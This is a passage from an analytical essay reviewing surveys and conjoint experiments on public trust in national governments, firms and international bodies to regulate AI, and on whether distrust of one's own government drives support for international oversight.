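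These results fit badly with the idea that people who distrust their own government look abroad. In Stanford HAI's figures, Americans trusted their government on AI less than people in any other country surveyed trusted theirs, yet in Li's survey Americans still trusted it more than the EU. People can distrust their government and still trust it more than the alternatives. Pew found nearly a tie, with 44 per cent of Americans trusting the United States to regulate AI and 43 per cent trusting the EU. Trust in the United States differed by party, at 54 per cent among Republicans and 36 per cent among Democrats.

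Chinese respondents may, out of fear, have reported more trust in their own government than they felt. The finding that they trusted the American government least is more believable, since expressing distrust of a rival carries no risk.

Li also found that people who thought AI was good for society, and people who favoured international cooperation, trusted a wide range of actors more, including the rival country. Pew found a similar pattern for views of AI in many more countries. The link with cooperation suggests that support for international oversight goes with a generally cooperative outlook. People may like the abstract idea of cooperation whether or not they are disappointed with their own government.

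### Who should run the most powerful systems

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey that also offered people a list of possible overseers. The survey reached 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research organisation RAND. When respondents were asked how important it was that someone monitor the most capable AI systems, 78 per cent rated it at least 6 out of 10, and 48 per cent rated it 10.

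Sargent and colleagues asked people whom they "would trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the American government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above. Among people who picked a definite option, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. The researchers conclude that many Americans trust international bodies to oversee AI, even though most also want their country to lead in AI.

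The question does not support so strong a conclusion. A public-private partnership could be entirely domestic, such as one between the Pentagon and a California company. A "multinational partnership" could be a group of governments, companies, or both. Managing and operating a system is also different from overseeing whoever runs it, so someone could want a private firm to operate a model and an international agency to inspect the firm.

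The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat it as expressing no opinion, which may be true of many respondents. But it is also the obvious answer for people who distrust everyone on the list, and they matter most here. If they find the government, the companies and the multinational partnership equally untrustworthy, they are an example of congruence. A separate "don't know" option would have shown how many respondents distrusted everyone listed.

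To find out who prefers what, Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit model, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of choosing a given option over a reference option, here "none of the above". Their figure for the importance of monitoring is 0.208 for a multinational partnership and 0.111 for the American government. To turn such a figure into odds, one raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to that power:

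*e*^0.208 ≈ 1.23 and *e*^0.111 ≈ 1.12

Each extra point of importance on the ten-point scale raises the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by 23 per cent and the odds of choosing the government by 12 per cent. For two people five points apart, the odds differ by a factor of about 2.8 for the partnership and 1.7 for the government. People who worry more about oversight seem to lean towards the international option. Concern about Chinese leadership in AI raises the odds of choosing the American government or private firms, but has no significant effect on choosing a multinational partnership.

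None of this tests compensation, because the model does not include trust in the government, or even party affiliation. Income provides the closest evidence, though it is indirect. Compared with people in households earning less than $25,000, those in households earning more than $50,000 had more than twice the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Richer people tend to trust institutions more, so this looks slightly more like congruence than compensation. It could equally mean that they were readier to give an opinion.

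### Wanting both kinds of regulation

The largest survey asked over 48,000 people in 47 countries about regulation between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the university and the accounting firm KPMG, reports that 76 per cent agreed that AI systems should be regulated by "international law and regulation", while 9 per cent disagreed. The lowest level of agreement in any country was 60 per cent.

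This is the best evidence that people like the idea of international rules for AI. It is very weak evidence that distrust of national governments increases that support, because people could agree with as many kinds of regulation as they wanted.

| Who should regulate AI | Agree |
|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% |
| Industry, government and regulators together | 71% |
| The government or existing regulators | 69% |
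| The industry that uses or develops AI | 65% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% |

The five percentages add up to 345, so the average person endorsed between three and four of the options. Since 76 per cent endorsed international law and 69 per cent endorsed their own government or regulators, at least 45 per cent must have endorsed both. Most people who favour international rules therefore also want national ones. At most 31 per cent can have wanted international rules without national regulation, and only they could be looking for a substitute.

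The researchers also asked how much confidence people had in their government "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". In 13 countries, including Greece, Hungary, Italy, Romania, Spain and the United States, at least half had little or no confidence. Majorities in all 13 still supported international regulation, but so did majorities in countries such as Norway and Singapore, where most people had confidence in their government. Because support was high in both groups, it reveals little about whether people want international regulation to make up for distrust of their own government. The confidence question was also about governments developing and using AI, and a person may fear what her police would do with it but trust the same state to regulate a foreign company.

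Demand for national regulation is just as widespread. *Click, Trust, Rule* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) reports a survey by Ipsos, Carleton University and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, of 13,515 internet users in 16 economies. The survey ran from 21 February to 7 March 2025, with 500 or 1,000 people in each economy. About 82 per cent agreed with the statement "My government needs to do more to regulate AI."

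In Kenya and South Africa, the two African countries surveyed, 86 per cent agreed that their government should do more, compared with 80 to 81 per cent in every other region. Trust in AI itself varied much more, from 31 per cent in North America to 76 per cent in Africa. Most respondents in both regions wanted their governments to do more, whether or not they trusted the technology. People who think poorly of their government apparently still want it to act when a survey offers no alternative. The statement was also easy to agree with because it left out any drawbacks of doing more.

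### What pollsters have left out

None of these questions describes a body with real powers. The EU is the only supranational regulator on any of the lists, but Pew did not tell respondents that the EU could demand access to a model or fine a company. "International law and regulation" names no institution, so respondents could imagine a treaty, the UN, or inspectors with the power to close a laboratory. The same person may like the idea of a treaty and object strongly to such inspectors.

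Pollsters have also missed the countries where governments are weakest. Nigeria is the most corrupt country in Pew's sample by Transparency International's index, with a score of 26, but 35 countries score lower, from Uganda at 25 to Somalia and South Sudan at 9. Neither Pew nor the Melbourne researchers surveyed Uganda or Guatemala, where people have had some experience of outsiders doing their government's work. They also left out Bulgaria, which shares the lowest score in the EU with Hungary, so the two surveys that would come closest to showing what the nurse's compatriots think don't include them.

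People who live under the weakest governments are hard to survey, and many of them have never used AI. But the theory of compensation is mainly about them, so it cannot be tested properly in Sweden and Japan. The results from Nigeria and Greece, the two countries with the largest gaps in favour of the EU, are at least a reason to survey people under the weakest governments.

In the Melbourne survey, 83 per cent of people were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic only 5 per cent were aware of one, although the EU AI Act had become law there a few months earlier. Very few people anywhere are therefore likely to have heard of the AI Office, the UN Panel or the network of national institutes. Experiments can avoid this problem by telling people what a body does before asking about it, as Lundgren and Tallberg did with AI. Surveys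 would have to ask whether people had heard of a body before asking whether they trusted it, and then report results separately for those who had and those who had not.

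## Experiments on how AI should be governed

Three quarters of people in the Melbourne survey endorsed international regulation of AI, but they could do so without giving anything up. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two proposals that differ in several features at once, so someone who wants international rules may have to accept a feature she dislikes to get them. Because the features vary at random, researchers can work out how much each one affects the choice.

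*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the experiment that bears most directly on international oversight of AI. Tallberg also co-wrote *Legitimacy Politics*. In December 2025, the polling company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults online for the study in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

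### How the choices work

The table shows one choice as a respondent might have seen it.

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | government authorities | technology firms |
| Where it would apply | national level | international level |

Each respondent made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. For each choice, she said which proposal she preferred, then rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Before each group of three, she read a short text on the benefits and risks of that use of AI.

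Someone who picks Proposal 1 may care only about safety and not have noticed that the rules would be national, and a single choice isn't enough to tell. But a computer drew the features at random, so across all 128,151 choices, international proposals were as likely as national ones to aim at safety or to come from governments. If people chose international proposals more often, the likely reason is that the rules would be international.

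For the seven countries together, the estimates combine into a simple sum. The percentage chance that someone prefers a proposal to a randomly drawn rival is:

43.7 + 12.5 (if it aims at safety) − 2.9 (if firms develop it) + 2.9 (if it is international)

Proposal 1 therefore has about a 56 per cent chance, and Proposal 2 about 44 per cent. People preferred safety to innovation, governments to firms, and international rules to national ones, but this last preference was only about a quarter as strong as their preference for safety.

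The 2.9 points slightly understate the preference for international proposals, because in 43 per cent of the pairs both proposals were at the same level and the level could not affect the choice. In the other 57 per cent, the gap must have been about 2.9 / 0.57, or 5 points, so the international proposal won roughly 53 times in 100. By the same calculation, safety beat innovation about 61 times in 100.

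The 53 to 47 preference is real, but most people do not seem to hold it strongly. Respondents chose the proposal on the left 55.8 per cent of the time regardless of its content, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered more than whether its rules were international. The random design stops this habit from biasing the results.

Judging by the ratings, people had little objection to any of the options. The most popular combination (safety, governments, international) would score about 4.8 out of 7 and the least popular (innovation, firms, national) about 4.5, both above the midpoint of 4. Most people who prefer international rules would apparently also accept national ones, as the overlapping answers in the Melbourne survey suggested.

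### Results by country

The effects differ widely between countries, which the averages don't show. The table gives the effect of each feature in percentage points. A negative number in the second column means that people preferred firms, and one in the third means that they preferred national rules.

| Country | Safety rather than innovation | Governments rather than firms | International rather than national |
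|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 | +7.0 |
| India | +3.0 | +1.6 | +5.4 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 |
| China | +1.3 | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |

Respondents in five of the seven countries favoured international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents favoured national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade and the environment, which found that people's preferences reflected their country's competitive position. As the two leading AI powers, the United States and China would give up the most freedom by accepting joint rules, and their citizens may be aware of this.

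The order of the other five countries gives only weak support for compensation. The preference for international rules was strongest in the three more corrupt countries, South Africa, India and Brazil, but chance could explain this, since even the largest gap among the five, between South Africa and the United Kingdom, is 3.6 points with a standard error of about 2.2. Among the three more corrupt countries, Brazil has the worst corruption score but the weakest preference for international rules, the opposite of what compensation predicts. Indians also favoured international rules although most of those whom Pew surveyed trusted India to regulate AI.

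The results for the three uses of AI also fit poorly with compensation. People who distrust their government should most want outside rules on policing, where the state uses AI on its own citizens. Yet international rules gained only 1.6 points in policing, compared with 2.2 in the workplace and 5.0 in warfare. People seem to want international rules mainly where one country's AI can harm another country. However, these are averages across all seven countries, and Germans may worry less about their police than South Africans do.

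### Trust in government

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people directly whether AI requires regulation. The average answer was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. They then compared people in the same country, holding age, education, income, ideology and several attitudes to AI constant.

People who distrust government wanted about as much AI regulation as people who trust it. People with high trust scored 0.12 points higher than people with low trust, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true difference is probably between zero and 0.3. By contrast, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as an opportunity. The question did not specify who would regulate.

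To see whether trust affects the choice of regulator, Lundgren and Tallberg split respondents at the median of trust in their national government. Their only comment on the comparison is that people with high trust favoured governments over firms more strongly than people with low trust did. They do not discuss whether the two groups also differed in their preference between national and international rules, which is the difference that would support or undermine compensation.

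They could test this with the data they have. They estimated the difference in preference for international rules between a small group of well-educated, well-paid professionals and people who were none of these things with a standard error of 1 point. Splitting the sample at the median level of trust in government would produce larger groups, so the same test would probably detect it if people with little trust favoured international rules by even 2 or 3 points more than others did.

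Their other results provide indirect evidence. Before the experiment, they asked respondents whether their country should work with others to solve global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. People who agreed clearly preferred international AI rules, while people who disagreed had almost no preference between the levels. If distrust of government made people turn to international rules, distrustful people should also have been more willing to give up sovereignty, but the correlation between trust in government and this willingness was 0.01.

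A correlation near zero is weaker evidence than it appears because it pools all seven countries. Pooling could hide opposite patterns within and between countries, as it did in the worked example of the clean and corrupt countries. Separate correlations for each country would show whether it does so here.

The median split may have a similar problem. If Lundgren and Tallberg used one median for all seven countries, the high-trust group would contain many Chinese respondents, who usually report high trust in their government and preferred governments to firms by a wider margin than respondents in the other countries. Part of the difference attributed to trust would then be a difference between China and the other countries.

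Respondents with more confidence in the UN preferred international rules only slightly more than those with less. This could mean that few respondents thought of the UN when they read "international level". Confidence in the UN is also a poor measure for testing whether people turn to international institutions to compensate for a government they distrust, because someone who rates both at 6 out of 7 doesn't need a substitute. It would be better to divide the sample by the gap between each respondent's trust in the UN and trust in their government.

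### When the alternative is a company

Brazilians preferred AI regulation written by firms to regulation written by governments, by 2.6 points. South Africans leaned the same way by 3.0 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both publics also favoured international rules. These results suggest that people who think poorly of their state may be willing to hand its work to a company, a possibility that most research on compensation has not considered.

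Lundgren and Tallberg offer this explanation, arguing that where states are less able to govern complex technologies, the public favours alternatives outside the state. They cite the experiment on foreign aid in Uganda. But none of the foreign donors in Uganda was a company supervising itself, and a firm that writes the rules for its own products has an obvious interest in weak ones.

Brazilians and South Africans preferred firms only on AI in the workplace, not on policing or warfare. If they wanted to keep a corrupt state away from AI, they should have preferred firms on policing most of all. They may have thought that rules about jobs and machinery are a matter for employers, a reason Lundgren and Tallberg also mention. In all seven countries combined, people had no clear preference between governments and firms on AI in the workplace, but they preferred governments on policing and warfare.

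India is a further difficulty. Its corruption score is close to those of Brazil and South Africa, and Indians, like South Africans, trusted technology companies much more than their government. Yet Indians slightly preferred governments over firms to write the rules, though the difference was not significant.

The evidence on individuals is mixed in the same way as the evidence on international bodies. Trust in government and trust in technology companies have a correlation of 0.44, the highest among all the attitudes that Lundgren and Tallberg compared, so people who distrust their government tend to distrust companies too. But when they have to choose between the two, they lean towards government less than people who trust it do.

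Other research suggests that distrust makes people less keen on strict rules. *Citizens' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain* (Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Pascal König and colleagues, in which people with little trust in their government and parliament were more likely to support voluntary AI rules or none at all. In the same study, people who thought policymakers incompetent were more willing to leave regulation to the market.

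This is compatible with the finding that trust does not predict support for regulation, because someone who agrees that AI "requires regulation" may mean a code of conduct that companies write for themselves.

In Spain, Miranda Olivares and colleagues found that support for AI regulation depended strongly on the EU and national governments sharing authority, and on the results people expected from regulation. The best predictor was whether a person generally favoured the state or the market. They conclude that Spaniards accept AI regulation as an expert-run supranational policy that protects people. This was a survey, so it cannot show that trust in Brussels causes the support, but it suggests that people's general view of markets affects their opinion of an AI regulator.

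People's openness to companies also has limits. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) describes a survey that a Dutch-based research programme conducted in April 2025 with 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. Overall, respondents did not want technology companies to develop AI without government restrictions. They wanted the government to decide whether AI is safe, and developers to design it to respect users' rights.

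The two sets of answers are compatible. A Brazilian may be happy for a software company to draft rules on workplace AI and still want the national government to be able to ban a dangerous product. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the firms would develop the regulation, and respondents did not learn who would enforce it. So the only evidence that people want companies to replace the state is a small preference in Brazil and a similar but uncertain one in South Africa, both limited to workplace AI.

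### What respondents thought they were choosing

The wording makes the experiment a weak test of compensation. The proposals named no international body and said only that some rules would be "agreed internationally by many countries", which describes a treaty better than an agency with inspectors. In half of the international proposals, "government authorities" would write the rules, and in the other half technology firms would.

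The nurse might well think that neither version would spare her from her own government, since her ministers would probably help negotiate the rules and then apply them. A distrustful person who rejected such a proposal might still welcome the AI Office. The modest preference for international rules in the experiment may therefore understate support for a truly independent body. It may equally overstate support for one that could overrule the respondent's country, since people read nothing about sovereignty in the proposals themselves.

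The order of the questions matters too. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about trust in the government, the UN and technology companies after the nine choices. By then respondents had spent several minutes reading about facial recognition, over-policing and missiles that need little human oversight, which may have lowered their trust in government. Respondents who had repeatedly chosen firms might also have reported less trust in their government to seem consistent, which would exaggerate the link between distrust and openness to firms. Willingness to give up sovereignty is a safer measure because they asked about it first.

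Opinions shifted even during the experiment. Respondents considered three subjects in random order, and their preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger for the last subject than for the first. Their preference for governments over firms also grew, by 3 to 4 points. Many respondents were probably forming their views as they went along, so a few days of news coverage might change those views too.

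Finally, the sample contains few people with little schooling, the group most relevant to compensation, because Dynata recruits through online panels, where they are scarce. They made up 3.8 per cent of the South African sample, 5.2 per cent of the Indian one and 3.0 per cent of the British one. To correct for this, Dynata gave some respondents more weight, and a few count as much as 16 or 17 average respondents.

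Heavy weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. A standard approximation for the effective size, when the average weight is 1, is:

number of people ÷ (1 + standard deviation of the weights²)

For South Africa this gives an effective sample of 2,026 / (1 + 2.37²), or about 306 people. India's 2,060 respondents give an effective sample of about 307, while China's 2,036 give more than 1,900. This is why the South African and Indian estimates are so uncertain. Without the weights, the results pointed in the same direction and were similar or slightly stronger, so the preference for international rules does not depend on a few heavily weighted respondents. But the result applies only to South Africans and Indians who answer online surveys, and many of the poorest people in both countries do not.

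### Who leads and who enforces

A larger experiment asked people about something closer to an actual institution. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, a set of presentation slides by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports a survey of 45,135 people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, conducted between June and August 2024. The researchers chose these countries partly because they account for more than 75 per cent of global investment in AI development. Respondents chose between proposals for a global agreement that varied in four ways.

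| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Number of countries taking part, out of 195 | 40, 80, 120 or 160 |
| Who leads the drafting | the UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil |
| Who enforces it | global, multilateral or domestic enforcement, or none |
| Subject | user data, job losses, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI risks in general |

These options combine into 480 possible proposals, compared with eight in the other experiment. Respondents' strongest preference was for agreements with broad membership. Respondents in every country preferred UN leadership, which fits the evidence that people like international organisations less when a great power leads them. They also strongly supported some of the enforcement mechanisms.

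No existing AI body combines UN leadership, broad membership and enforcement. The UN Panel lacks enforcement, and the AI Office lacks the other two.

Support for global enforcement does not show that people want protection from their own government, because someone who fully trusts her government may still want it if she expects other countries to cheat. The best test would be the choice between domestic and global enforcement, since people who distrust their own officials should prefer global enforcement. Gallego and colleagues divide respondents by age, sex, education, employment, income, ideology and nationalism, but not by trust in government. They found that highly educated people and young people were somewhat more supportive of global AI governance.

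In an experiment by Gallego and colleagues, proposals to protect user data won more support than proposals on autonomous weapons or job losses, even though people named those two risks most often when asked directly about the risks of AI. This complicates the idea that support for international rules is strongest on the risks people fear most. Gallego and colleagues are unsure why data protection won more support, but suggest that people may expect governance to work better for privacy.

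If they are right, people judge an agreement partly by whether it can succeed. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for international rules was strongest in warfare. This does not necessarily contradict the claim, because they compared international with national rules on the same subject. A person can believe that only international rules could restrain military AI and still doubt that any government would obey them. Similarly, widespread fear of AI would not give a body concerned with catastrophic risks much support if people thought it had no chance of controlling the companies or armies involved.

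There appears to be no full paper on this experiment, only the slides, but two of the researchers, Gallego and Kuo, have presented a companion study from the same six countries. *Preferences over AI Regulation* tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, and the alternatives to government. All three kinds of argument could change support for regulation in most of the countries, and arguments about costs lowered it the most. Support for AI regulation is high, but it is therefore easy to reduce, and an industry campaign could probably do so without mentioning government honesty.

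Neither of the two large conjoint studies included a country from central or eastern Europe, where trust in the EU most exceeds trust in national governments. *Designing for trust* (Leidorf-Tidå and König, 2026), presented in April 2026, describes a conjoint experiment in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden. The experiment tests which kinds of regulator people expect to be most effective at controlling AI, and how they want different groups to take part.

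The countries studied are well suited to testing compensation, because Lithuania and Romania belong to that region, while Swedes tend to trust their national institutions more than the EU. If Romanians gave more weight than Swedes to a European regulator, that would be evidence of compensation at the country level. The abstract contains no results and does not specify whether a European or other international body was among the options.
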